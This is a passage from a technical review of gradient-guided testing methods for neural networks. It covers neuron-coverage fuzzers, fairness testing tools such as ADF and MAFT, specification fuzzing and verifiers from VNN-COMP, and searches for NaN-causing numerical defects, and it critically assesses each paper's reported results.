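ADAPT changes the input by a plain gradient step on the sum of the ten outputs and, like DLFuzz, uses each gradient three times. The objective has no term for misclassification, so any errors ADAPT finds are a by-product of raising neurons' outputs.

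Lee and colleagues compared strategies on four networks, allowing ten minutes per image on the small ones and an hour on the large ones. They kept the L2 distance from the original within 0.05 on average. ADAPT reached the highest coverage in every setting. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, it reached 67.8%, while the next best strategy reached 49.5%. The table gives the errors found on VGG-19 from ten photographs with top-k coverage as the goal, which counts a neuron as covered if it is among the k most active in its layer. Each wrong label counts once per photograph.

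| Strategy | Misclassified images per photograph | Wrong labels in total | Photographs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3,323 | 300 | 10 |
| DLFuzz, most activated neurons | 5,092 | 6 | 5 |
| DLFuzz, three strategies in turn | 673 | 65 | 7 |
| DeepXplore, inactive neurons | 164 | 15 | 4 |
| Random neurons | 126 | 10 | 4 |

DLFuzz's first strategy produced the most misclassified images, so it would have ranked above ADAPT by that count. But it produced almost no variety, because it kept increasing the activation of the same neurons. Lee and colleagues ran DeepXplore with one model and known labels, so the DeepXplore row reflects only how that tool chooses neurons.

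The learned weights conflicted with both earlier strategies. On VGG-19, "never activated", the property that DeepXplore targets, was among the three features with the lowest weights. On the two small networks, the lowest three included "activated most often", which DLFuzz targets by default.

Lee and colleagues also report that coverage correlated strongly with the number of different wrong labels, but only weakly with the number of misclassified images. This gives coverage some support, but only from a comparison of a handful of tools. A tool that keeps changing its target neurons also keeps changing the direction of its steps, which could increase both coverage and the variety of wrong labels without one causing the other.

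### Random steps and suspicious neurons

*testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of earlier elements. For images, it draws the step size and the number of gradient steps at random from preset ranges, so one seed gives many different tests. PGD gets its variety from random starting points instead. For text, testRNN replaces words with synonyms or inserts, swaps and deletes words at random.

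The tool accepts a test only if it lies within a chosen L2 distance of its seed, and counts it as an error if the label changes. It then measures coverage with metrics suited to LSTMs, such as the share of time steps at which at least one test changes the memory by more than a threshold. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept coverage out of the search objective. A search that optimizes for coverage can raise it without testing the network any better, so coverage would no longer be useful as an independent check.

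Rashedi and Schupp, in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2025), choose neurons by their association with errors. They build on DeepFault, an earlier tool that borrowed the method from software debugging, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs mostly in failing tests. For each neuron they count how often it is active when the network is wrong and when it is right. One of their two formulas, known as Ochiai, is

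suspiciousness = w / √(W · A)

where w is the number of misclassified images that activate the neuron, W is the number of misclassified images, and A is the number of images that activate the neuron. Suppose that a network misclassifies 10 of 100 images. A neuron that is active on 8 of the errors and 32 of the correct answers scores 8/√(10 · 40) = 0.4. A neuron that is active on 9 of the errors and 81 of the correct answers scores 9/√(10 · 90) = 0.3. The second is active on more of the errors but is less suspicious, because it is active on almost everything.

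The search then raises the outputs of the most suspicious neurons in one layer. It needs only the part of the network up to that layer, so the backward pass is shorter and uses less memory. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm adds the gradient multiplied by a constant, rather than using the gradient's sign.

The new method used less graphics memory than FGSM on two CIFAR-10 networks but took much longer. To generate 1,000 images on each network, it used at most 2,106 mebibytes and took about 550 seconds in total, compared with 6,414 mebibytes and about 100 seconds for FGSM. Processing fewer images at once would also reduce FGSM's memory use and may be simpler. On small networks, the new method was faster for large batches, taking 1.06 seconds for 9,000 images compared with FGSM's 1.68 seconds.

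Success depended heavily on where Rashedi and Schupp cut the network. When the method used 36% of one network's parameters, 60.2% of the images ended in the target class, compared with 6.7% when it used only 464 parameters. In a later test with about half of the same network, the rate was again close to 6.7%, and it barely changed with the number of neurons, the number of iterations or the step size. Because the rate was so steady, it may mostly reflect mistakes the network was already making.

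The method doesn't limit the total change to an image, so some of its successes are doubtful. On one MNIST network, ten iterations caused 63% of the images to be classified as 0, the target class. Rashedi and Schupp note that people could hardly recognise the original digits and that the images looked more like a 0. Classifying such images as 0 is arguably correct.

### Whether coverage finds more errors

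*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether sets of tests with higher coverage are also better tests, as most of these tools assume. To do this, it adds a coverage term to two existing attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's.

Their term treats the outputs of a layer as a distribution and penalises its distance from a uniform one. This pulls the layer's neurons towards the same level of activity, so inactive neurons tend to become active. They varied the weight of the term from 0 to 100,000 and applied the attacks to eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. Each set of tests began with 100 images spread evenly over the classes. They produced 2,095 sets, with over 200,000 images in total.

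They judged each set in three ways:

- Errors found: the share of changed images that the network got wrong.
- Naturalness: the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image clearly and the set covers many classes, and the FID between the set and the original images.
- Impartiality: how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes.

For each criterion, they computed 64 correlations with coverage across different networks, attacks and activation thresholds. If coverage is useful, these correlations should be strongly positive, which they defined as 0.7 or more.

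| Criterion | Strong and in the predicted direction | In the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% with the largest weight on it. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to produce an effective set of tests. They found that some classes already activate more neurons than others, so searching for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes.

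The results are good evidence against using coverage as a general sign of test quality, but weaker evidence that coverage reduces the number of errors found. Averaged over the networks, the correlations of coverage with errors are between −0.10 and 0.10 in seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. On ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations are moderately positive, between 0.52 and 0.59.

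The fall from 65% to 35% also has a simple explanation. Attack and coverage are parts of the same objective, so giving coverage more weight reduces the attack's influence on each step. Any unrelated second aim could have a similar effect. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they show a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless. They warn against using it as the goal of a search, which Huang and colleagues had avoided a year earlier.

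Their results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues because their measures differ. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how many of 100 images the network got wrong, while Lee and colleagues counted how many different wrong labels each photograph could lead to. Coverage could help find more wrong labels per photograph without increasing the number of images the network gets wrong. The searches also differ, as one evens out activation across a whole layer and the other raises the activation of ten chosen neurons.

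Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure means very little without it. On the unchanged images, the eight networks averaged 85.6% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75.

### Small budgets and the variety of tests

Most of these tools copy the seed's label to the new input, which they justify by keeping the changes small. For example, if no pixel may change by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a white stroke stays at 0.9 or above and its black background at 0.1 or below, so a handwritten 7 remains a 7.

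The same budget rules out many harmless changes. If a digit moves one pixel to the right, the pixels along the edges of its strokes can change by almost the full range from 0 to 1. People would still read the same digit, but the shifted image is far outside the budget, as is a 7 with a longer stroke or a different slant. Any two tests made from the same seed differ by at most 0.2 in each pixel, so more tests mostly add more faint patterns to the same picture. If a neuron responds to a stroke that the seed doesn't have, the search can activate it only with a faint pattern that has the same effect on the network.

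DeepXplore's lighting constraint limits the kind of change instead of its size, which allows larger changes. Darkening a whole photograph by 30 grey levels is a large change in the L-infinity norm, but it usually leaves the contents recognisable. Each such constraint covers only one kind of variation, and someone has to write new ones for each type of data.

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) argues that tools such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz test how a model handles corrupted inputs but give little information about how it handles new ones. Its tool changes a description of the input instead of the pixels. It converts a handwritten digit into smooth curves defined by control points, moves a control point, and redraws the digit, so the strokes stay clean even when many pixels change. In a film review it replaces or adds words, and in a driving simulator it reshapes the road.

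XMutant still uses gradients, but only to decide what to change. It computes a local explanation, a map of how much each part of the input affects the model's output. Some of its explanation methods average the input gradient over several noisy or scaled copies of the input. The tool is more likely to pick control points near the most influential areas, and it also uses the map to choose which direction to move them. It needs no optimiser for the pixels, because the redrawing step produces them.

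Chen and colleagues compared XMutant with DeepJanus, which changes the same kind of description at random. On digits, XMutant found up to 125% more failures and found them up to seven times faster. This result supports using the model's internal information to guide the search, whatever form the changes take. They also report that gradient-guided changes to raw pixels produced only corrupted inputs, while XMutant's failures looked natural and resembled the model's training data.

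People and automated checkers assessed the XMutant inputs that caused failures. The human assessors judged about 90% of them valid, meaning recognisable as inputs for the task, but found that only about 70% kept the original label. Moving a control point can turn a 4 into something closer to a 9, and a network that then classifies it as a 9 has made no mistake. Roughly 30 of every 100 apparent failures may therefore not be errors. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found no changed identities among DLFuzz's 366 images. XMutant's larger changes give more varied tests, but someone has to check the labels before counting the failures.

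## Searching for breaches of a fairness rule or a formal specification

A person has to look at a redrawn digit to decide whether a model has misread it, but a program can check some other requirements by running the model. These requirements specify how the model's outputs must behave whatever the correct answer is, so they serve as the test oracle. A fairness rule may require a lender's model to treat two applicants alike if they differ only in race. A formal specification may require a classifier to give the same answer for every image in a defined region.

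### Two records, one decision

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests individual fairness. The tester lists the protected attributes, such as age, race or gender. A record is discriminatory if changing only protected attributes can change the model's label. To check a record, a program tries every other combination of protected values and compares the labels. If gender is the only protected attribute and has two values, this takes one extra run of the model. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of combinations.

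This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of fairness. A model that refuses everyone in certain postcodes passes the test even if postcode is closely correlated with race, because the test holds the postcode fixed.

Earlier tools searched without gradients. AEQUITAS draws records at random, then explores around the discriminatory ones, learning which attributes are worth changing. It applies what it learns to all records alike. Symbolic Generation (SG) approximates the model near a record with a decision tree and uses a constraint solver to reach other branches of the tree. Zhang and colleagues' tool, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), uses the input gradient at each record.

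### ADF's global and local phases

The global phase starts from a real record and looks for a discriminatory one nearby. It repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. Check the record, and stop if it is discriminatory.
2. Otherwise, change its protected attributes to whichever values alter the model's output most. This gives a partner record.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for both records.
4. Move each unprotected attribute by one unit if its two derivatives have the same sign, and leave it alone if they don't. Both records get the same change.
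5. Clip every attribute to its valid range.

Apart from the skipped attributes, this is I-FGSM with a step size of 1 and no budget, applied to two inputs at once. An ordinary attack on the first record could move both records across the decision boundary together, which would not reveal any discrimination. Zhang and colleagues also adapted ADF to text, where it replaces words instead of adding units. On text, the paired search found 22% and 18% more discriminatory comments than the two single-input attacks they had based it on.

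The local phase takes each discriminatory record and tries up to 1,000 small changes. The aim is now to preserve the two labels, so ADF favours attributes that have little effect. For each unprotected attribute, it adds the absolute derivatives of the two records and takes the reciprocal of the sum. It scales these reciprocals to add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities of choosing each attribute. It then moves the chosen attribute one unit up or down at random. The global phase, by contrast, ignores the size of the derivatives.

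### One loan application

Suppose a lender's model scores applications using four whole-number fields and approves those that score above 0. The score is a weighted sum of the fields, minus 1. Age group is the protected attribute, and it changes the weight of one field, time in the current job. The applicant is under 40, and the partner record is identical except that its age group is 40 or over.

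| Field and range | Seed | Weight, under 40 | Weight, 40 or over | Step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income band, 0 to 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 5 |
| Debt band, 0 to 9 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1 | 3 |
| Job-tenure band, 0 to 5 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | none | 3 |
| Guarantors, 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |

The seed scores 1.4 and its partner 0.5, so the model approves both. Lowering the score raises the loss for "approve", so ADF lowers income and raises debt. It skips job tenure because the two derivatives differ in sign. The step would take the number of guarantors to −1, so ADF clips it to 0. The new scores are 0.3 and −0.6, so the model now approves the younger applicant and refuses the older one.

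Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as making the two outputs as different as possible. But in this example, the step leaves the gap at 0.9 and succeeds because it moves the pair until the boundary falls between them. In the local phase, ADF would pick job tenure about half the time, and moving it one band either way does not remove the discrimination.

Changing several fields at once can also miss a breach. If the score subtracted 1.4 instead of 1, the model would give the seed 1.0 and the partner 0.1. The same step would lower these scores to −0.1 and −1.0, and the model would refuse both. Lowering income alone would give 0.5 and −0.4, which is a breach.

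The fields hold whole numbers, so ADF's unit steps need clipping but no rounding. An optimiser with smaller steps would need both. Adam with a step size of 0.3 would move income from 6 to 5.7 and debt from 2 to 2.3, and rounding would undo both changes. A second step would change the record, but only if the search kept the unrounded values. Scaling each step precisely therefore helps little when the smallest valid change is one unit.

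Unit steps make less sense for categories. In Zhang and colleagues' census example, the seed has the code 100 for native country, which means the value is missing. A step of −1 gives 99, and clipping changes this to 39, the highest valid code, so the record gains a country only because of that country's place in the list.

### What ADF found

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with AEQUITAS on datasets of census records, a bank's marketing records and credit applications. For each dataset, each tool tried 1,000 starting records (600 for the credit applications) and up to 1,000 changes around each success.

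| Data and protected attribute | Found by AEQUITAS | Found by ADF | ADF's successful starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 658 of 1,000 |
| Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 456 of 1,000 |
| Census, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 334 of 1,000 |
| Bank, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 872 of 1,000 |
| Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 594 of 600 |
| Credit, gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 451 of 600 |

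ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS on average, but the totals consist almost entirely of inputs close to one another. The 47,644 census records for gender come from 334 starting points, about 143 each, and many must differ by only a few units. The number of successful starting points is a better measure of how widely the model discriminates, and ADF leads there too, with 334 compared with 37 for AEQUITAS.

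SG's success rate was closer to ADF's, with 41.5% of its attempts succeeding compared with 42.8% for ADF. But ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory records in 500 seconds. Its advantage was almost entirely speed, since computing a gradient is much faster than running a constraint solver.

### EIDIG and MAFT

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *MAFT* how a later tool, EIDIG, altered ADF. EIDIG differentiates the model's confidence in its current answer instead of the loss. It adds momentum to the global phase, keeping half of the accumulated gradient at each step. In the local phase, it saves gradient computations by reusing the same attribute probabilities for several steps (five in their tests).

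The first change often makes no difference to a sign step. If p is the model's confidence in the correct label, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. Lowering p and raising the loss therefore give the same signs. The two rules give different steps when the model has mislabelled the seed. ADF's published algorithm uses the label recorded in the dataset. If that label is "approve" and the model predicts "refuse", raising the loss strengthens the refusal and moves the record away from the boundary. EIDIG always lowers confidence in the model's own prediction, which moves the record towards the boundary.

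This also lets EIDIG turn back after overshooting, though turning back may not help. In the loan example with 1.4 subtracted, EIDIG would alternate between a pair that the model approves and a pair that the model refuses, and momentum at this strength would not stop it.

MAFT keeps EIDIG's procedure but estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so it needs no access to the weights. For each attribute i it computes

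g_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

where f is the model's output and x + h·e_i is the record with attribute i raised by h. A record with n attributes needs n + 1 runs of the model, which MAFT puts through in batches. This is practical for a dozen census fields. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,529 runs for one gradient.

In theory, a smaller h gives a more accurate derivative, but rounding errors swamp very small differences, and MAFT did worse than ADF with h at 10⁻⁶ or below. Wang and colleagues recommend h = 1. For whole-number fields, the resulting estimate may be a better guide than the true derivative, because it measures the effect of the smallest change the search can make.

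Their main comparison covers 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with three runs of each:

| MAFT compared with | Discriminatory records found | Records found per second |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 7.9% more | 70.8% more |
| EIDIG | 5.6% more | 15.9% fewer |
| AEQUITAS | 1,369% more | 28.4% fewer |

Pairwise t-tests showed no significant difference between ADF, EIDIG and MAFT in the number of records found, or between EIDIG and MAFT in speed. These results are therefore not good evidence that momentum exposes more discrimination. The averages suggest that EIDIG ran about twice as fast as ADF, possibly because its local phase needs less computation.

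### Records that could not exist

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, object that these tools check whether each value is valid but not whether the whole record makes sense. A search may report that a model discriminates when it grants a loan to a 10-year-old, but such a case is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants. ADF limits each field to its range but does not keep age consistent with income or job tenure.

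Their own tool, also called Latent Imitator, searches among records that a generator produces. The generator is half of a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce realistic data while the other learns to tell it from real data. It turns a list of random numbers z into a record. The tool generates a million records, has the model under test label them, and keeps those with confident labels. It then fits a flat boundary between the two labels in the space of z:

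w · z + b = 0

With w scaled to length 1, a single step takes any z to this boundary:

z₀ = z − (w · z + b)w

The tool also tests one point 0.3 away on each side, because the model's real boundary isn't flat. It converts all three points into records, changes the protected attribute in each and compares the labels. It doesn't need the model's gradients or repeated steps.

Xiao and colleagues measure naturalness by comparing individual fields, and the relations between pairs of fields, in the generated records with those in the original data. A score of 100% means a perfect match. The table gives averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, for neural networks of the kind that ADF tests.

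| | ADF | EIDIG | Latent Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory records found in an hour | 7,987 | 8,222 | 149,711 |
| Naturalness | 69.1% | 69.0% | 81.3% |

EIDIG was only about 3% faster than ADF here, so its advantage in Wang and colleagues' tests evidently depends on the set-up.

The naturalness score only partly answers the objection. It describes a whole collection of records, so a collection with a high score can still contain an impossible record. The tool also changes the protected attribute after generating a record, which can make the result unrealistic. For example, if a record describes someone as a husband, changing only the gender produces a second record that the generator would rarely create.

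Retraining gives a more practical test. Xiao and colleagues enlarged the training data by 30% with generated records, then measured the share of the original records that were still discriminatory. For age in the bank data, the share fell from 27.9% to 27.1% with ADF's records and to 17.0% with Latent Imitator's. The model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.3% and 92.5% respectively. Zhang and colleagues had reported that retraining with ADF's records reduced discrimination by 57.2% on average, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how one retrains the model and measures discrimination.

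Given the starting figure of 27.9%, a tester who changed the age in each existing bank record would find thousands of breaches without any search. Generated records are more useful for retraining, or for a model whose breaches are rare among real records.

### Writing a specification as an objective

The fairness rule compares two outputs. Many formal specifications instead describe a region of inputs and a condition that every output from that region must meet. The region is usually a box, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input component. For a classifier that should keep the answer c*, the condition is that the margin stays positive:

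m(x) = min over c ≠ c* of (f_c*(x) − f_c(x)) > 0, for all x with l ≤ x ≤ u

Here f_c is the raw score for class c, so the margin m is the score gap that some attacks use as their loss. A search lowers m inside the box, and the first input with m at or below 0 is a counterexample. When there are several classes, the same classification loss can occur with a right or a wrong answer, so a search that raises this loss has to check the margin separately.

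Suppose the specification for the three-input classifier requires the score s to stay above 0 when no input component changes by more than 0.15. I-FGSM refutes this by finding an input with a score of −0.023. With a limit of 0.1, the lowest score it can reach is 0.088. This failure to find a breach proves that the specification holds at the smaller limit, because the score is linear and the search ends at the worst corner of the box. A failed search on an ordinary network would not prove that the specification holds.

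Other specifications combine several conditions. Suppose a counterexample needs one output y₁ above 5 and another, y₂, below 0. The search can raise

J(x) = min(y₁ − 5, −y₂)

which is positive only when both conditions hold. If y₁ is 7 and y₂ is 3, J is −3 and its gradient depends only on y₂. Lowering y₂ may bring y₁ back below 5, so the search can switch back and forth between the two. When any of several combinations would count as a counterexample, J is the largest of their separate values.

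*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes specifications for tasks other than image classification. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft, and there are ten properties to check. Networks for database systems must give a larger output for a larger input, so checking this rule involves comparing pairs of inputs, as in fairness testing.

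### Fuzzing many specifications at once

In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) build a fuzzer that tests a network against up to 199 specifications at once. It adds one layer before the network to keep each input within its allowed ranges and another after it to check the output condition. A graphics processor can then change and test the whole batch in parallel.

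Like DLFuzz, it keeps a pool of inputs to build on, and it prefers those that broke a specification or, with a tenth of the weight, activated new neurons. At each round it applies one kind of change to the whole batch:

- Gradient, with probability 0.5: start from a random point nearby and take one or more sign steps that raise the classification loss.
- Random, with probability 0.3: add Gaussian noise.
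- Boundary, with probability 0.2: move every component by the same fraction of its step size, up or down at random.

It then projects each input onto its box, which stays centred on the original input, so repeated changes cannot move the input outside the box.

The step size for component i is s(u_i − l_i), where l_i and u_i are the box's lower and upper bounds for that component and s is a fraction such as 0.1. If a controller's specification lets a distance vary over 1,000 metres and an angle over 0.2 radians, s = 0.1 gives steps of 100 metres and 0.02 radians. A simpler version of the fuzzer multiplies s by the average width, which gives a step of about 50 for both inputs and moves the angle to one end of its interval every time. Adam would not correct this, because it moves each component by roughly the same α, whatever its units.

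The fraction s grows each time the fuzzer selects the same input again, from 0.1 to 0.19 and then to 0.271. The increasing step size helps the fuzzer leave an area it has already explored, whereas Auto-PGD shrinks its steps to settle on a peak.

Zhang and Sui compared their fuzzer with their own version of a conventional one, which handles one input at a time with a fixed step. They gave their fuzzer 60 seconds for each network and the baseline 60 seconds for each specification.

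| Benchmark | Violating inputs, baseline → batch | Inputs per second, baseline → batch |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 19,229 → 75,208 | 80 → 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14,562 → 61,527 | 15 → 524 |
| TinyImageNet | 16,890 → 25,274 | 11 → 431 |

Most of the gain comes from batching. On CIFAR-100, with s near its default, a separate step size for each component gave about as many violations as a single averaged step size. On TinyImageNet, with s = 0.05, separate step sizes gave 38% more violations. These benchmarks are a weak test of separate step sizes, because an image specification usually gives every pixel nearly the same range.

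The counts are also hard to interpret because they measure violating inputs rather than violated specifications, and the fuzzer is designed to return to inputs that have already succeeded. Kaulen and colleagues state that about 18% of the CIFAR-100 specifications in the competition have known counterexamples, or roughly 36 of the 199 that the fuzzer ran. If the fuzzer found violations of only those, it found about 1,700 inputs for each. The baseline's time to its first violation is also suspicious because it is just over 60 seconds, the length of one run, on all three benchmarks. The program may have recorded results only when a run ended, though Zhang and Sui attribute the delay to low throughput.

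The experiment used a fixed mix of sign steps and random changes, so it doesn't show how many violations came from each. It also didn't include Adam or Adadelta.

### Why verifiers search before they prove

A verifier tries to prove that no input in the box breaks the specification. Most verifiers compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. If the lower bound on the margin is above 0, the specification holds. These bounds are usually too loose, so a verifier may split the problem into smaller parts and compute tighter bounds for each, which can take minutes or much longer.

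If a counterexample exists, no proof can succeed, and a search may find the counterexample in a fraction of the time a proof attempt would take. Verifiers can search first and attempt a proof only if the search fails. They can also search during the proof, in the parts of the box where the limits do not yet rule out a counterexample, and stop as soon as they find one.

The competition awards 10 points for either a correct proof or a correct counterexample and none for an unresolved case, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. This makes counterexamples easier to check than proofs.

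NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a rough estimate of the set of outputs the network can produce from inputs in the box, then tighter estimates, and finally the exact set where possible.

SobolBox, which came last of the seven ranked tools, relies on search alone. It spreads sample points evenly through the box and refines the most extreme ones with L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that respects upper and lower limits. If it finds no violation, it may report that the specification holds, although even a thorough search can miss a violation. Its description calls such a report "high-confidence but unsound".

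Failing to find a counterexample with PGD does not prove that a specification holds. Every specification in SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, has a counterexample, and its designers hid some of them where PGD has difficulty finding them. A tool that reports a proof of any of these specifications is wrong, probably because of a bug. For another benchmark, based on vision transformers, the designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 gradient steps per specification, and removed the specifications it broke. They still present the rest as open problems for verifiers. Zhang and Sui likewise say that their fuzzer cannot certify safety.

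The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed bounds on the outputs with repeated splitting. Its entry in the competition report describes these proof methods but doesn't specify an update rule for finding counterexamples. Its developers also designed SoundnessBench and the transformer benchmark, and used PGD to select test cases for them. The verifier itself may use a different method, so its first place isn't evidence for either sign steps or Adam.

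### When a counterexample is not a mistake

A counterexample proves that the network breaks the specification as written, but this is an error in the network only if the specification describes the right behaviour for every input in the box.

Suppose a handwritten 8 has faint strokes on its left side, with a brightness of 0.3. If every pixel may change by up to 0.3, the allowed images include one in which those strokes have vanished, leaving a 3. A network that classifies this image as a 3 is right, but the specification requires an 8, so the search reports a violation. A verifier would correctly reject the network under this specification, but retraining the network on the image with the label 8 would train it to misclassify a 3.

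Such cases should be rare in the traffic-sign specifications, which allow changes of 1 to 15, presumably in grey levels out of 255. Zhang and Sui count an input as a violation whenever the network's top class differs from the recorded label, and don't discuss whether the image still shows the same sign.

In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, each box encloses the numerical representations of a sentence and its paraphrases, and the network must classify every point in the box as positive. A counterexample may lie between the paraphrases, at a point that doesn't represent any sentence a user could type, and the network would still fail the formal test.

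## Finding numerical failures and valid inputs for compiler tests

An output of "not a number" (NaN) or infinity is a sign of an error, so a test can check for it without a label or a specification. A gradient search can look for values that cause such an output, and finding them confirms that the network's code contains a numerical defect.

Deep-learning compilers turn the description of a network into fast code for particular hardware. Testers compare the results of that code with those of a trusted program, but the comparison means little once NaN appears. They therefore use almost the same search for the opposite purpose, to find values that avoid NaN.

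Both searches change the network's weights along with its input. They have no budget either, because no label has to stay the same.

### How NaN and infinity arise

Networks usually store numbers in a 32-bit format with a largest value of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ and a smallest positive value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. A result that is too large becomes infinity, and one that is too small becomes zero. An operation without a meaningful answer, such as 0/0, gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so one bad value can spread through the rest of the network.

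| Operator | Inputs that fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log(x) | x = 0, or x below 0 | −infinity, or NaN |
| √x | x below 0 | NaN |
| x/y | y = 0 | infinity, or NaN if x is also 0 |
| exp(x) | x above about 88.7 | infinity |
| x^y | negative x with fractional y, or very large values | NaN, or infinity |

Programmers often guard against these cases, but the guards can fail. Yan, Chen and colleagues, in *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (2021), describe a program that computes log(10⁻¹⁰ + 1 − p), where p is a probability. The 10⁻¹⁰ should keep the logarithm's input above zero when p is 1. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so 10⁻¹⁰ + 1 rounds to 1 and the guard has no effect. In their case, the computed p was slightly above 1, which made the logarithm's input negative and the result NaN.

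Another program divided by √v + κ, with a small κ to prevent division by zero. Its output was fine when v was 0, but the derivative of √v is infinite there, so training produced NaN.

### GRIST's search for a failure

GRIST, a tool by Yan and colleagues, first scans a program for operations that could fail and for the external values that feed them, such as training samples and random initial weights. It then builds a loss for each risky operation and uses the gradient to change the external values until the operation fails.

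GRIST starts from the program's own input and initial weights. In 63 programs with 79 known defects, it triggered 78 of the defects, each within 30 minutes. It triggered 76 of them in all ten repeated runs, compared with 37 when the programs ran on their own inputs.

The first figure overstates how well GRIST finds defects. According to GRIST's code repository, 56 of the 79 defects were added to the collection because GRIST or DEBAR, a tool that analyses a program without running it, had found them. The collection will therefore contain few defects that both tools miss.

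### Random samples before gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the starting point of the search in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*. Their tool, RANUM, draws 100 random sets of inputs and weights from their valid ranges and stops if any of them causes a failure. Otherwise, it starts from the sample with the lowest loss and runs up to 100 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 1. They took the idea of random starts from adversarial attacks.

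They ran each tool ten times on each of the 79 defects:

| Method | Successful runs, of 790 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| RANUM | 790 (100%) | 6.66 seconds |
| GRIST | 766 (96.96%) | 115.30 seconds |
| Random sampling alone | 760 (96.20%) | not given |

GRIST took 17.32 times as long as RANUM on average. That ratio probably understates the difference on most defects. One defect, at 439 seconds per run, accounts for 84% of RANUM's total time. GRIST failed on this defect in all ten runs, and its published average matches the individual times only if this defect is counted as zero seconds. Without that defect, the averages are about 1.1 seconds for RANUM and 117 seconds for GRIST.

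The last row of the table suggests that most of these defects are easy to trigger. One of Li and colleagues' examples shows why. A small model multiplies two inputs by four weights, adds two biases, and converts the two resulting scores into probabilities. It then takes the logarithm of each probability p and of 1 − p. RANUM's failing test has scores of 100.9 and −100.9, so the smaller probability is about 10⁻⁸⁸, which rounds to zero.

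A much smaller gap between the scores, about 17, would also have been enough, because the larger probability then rounds to 1 and log(1 − p) fails. The inputs, weights and biases can each range from −10 to 10, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 67 and most random draws cause a failure.

Random sampling does badly when few values cause a failure, as with a division that fails only if the divisor is almost exactly zero. On one such defect, RANUM took 24.4 seconds, while GRIST took 1.8 seconds because the program's own input happened to be close to a failing one. RANUM needed its gradient steps to succeed in the 30 runs where sampling alone failed. Li and colleagues did not test another optimiser in place of Adam.

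### From a unit test to a system test

RANUM first finds a set of weights and an input that together cause a numerical failure, which Li and colleagues call a unit test. A developer could object that training would never produce those weights, so RANUM also looks for a system test, a training example and an input. Training the network on the example must produce weights with which the input causes a failure.

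RANUM considers a single training step. If w₀ is the initial weights, w the weights from the unit test, and γ the learning rate used in training, the training example x must satisfy

∇loss(x; w₀) = (w₀ − w)/γ

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. In the small model above, one of the weights has to rise from −0.1 to 5. RANUM finds the training example (5.635, −5.635), labelled as the first class. The untrained model gives that class a probability of only 0.095, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the first score is −0.905. With γ = 1, one training step adds 0.905 × 5.635, or about 5.1, to the weight. It also raises the first bias from 0 to about 0.9, as the unit test requires.

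To find such an example, RANUM minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The method comes from an attack that reconstructs private training data from the gradients that data produced. It differentiates a gradient, which is a problem with the common activation function ReLU. ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight lines and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. RANUM therefore replaces ReLU's derivative, only during this search, with that of softplus, a smooth curve that stays close to ReLU. It then checks the training example on the original network.

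RANUM found a system test in 733 of 790 runs (92.78%), in 17.3 seconds on average. Random sampling for both steps succeeded in 649 runs (82.15%) and took 334 seconds. RANUM's failures came from six defects, of which four involved operators that pass back little or no gradient and two involved divisions.

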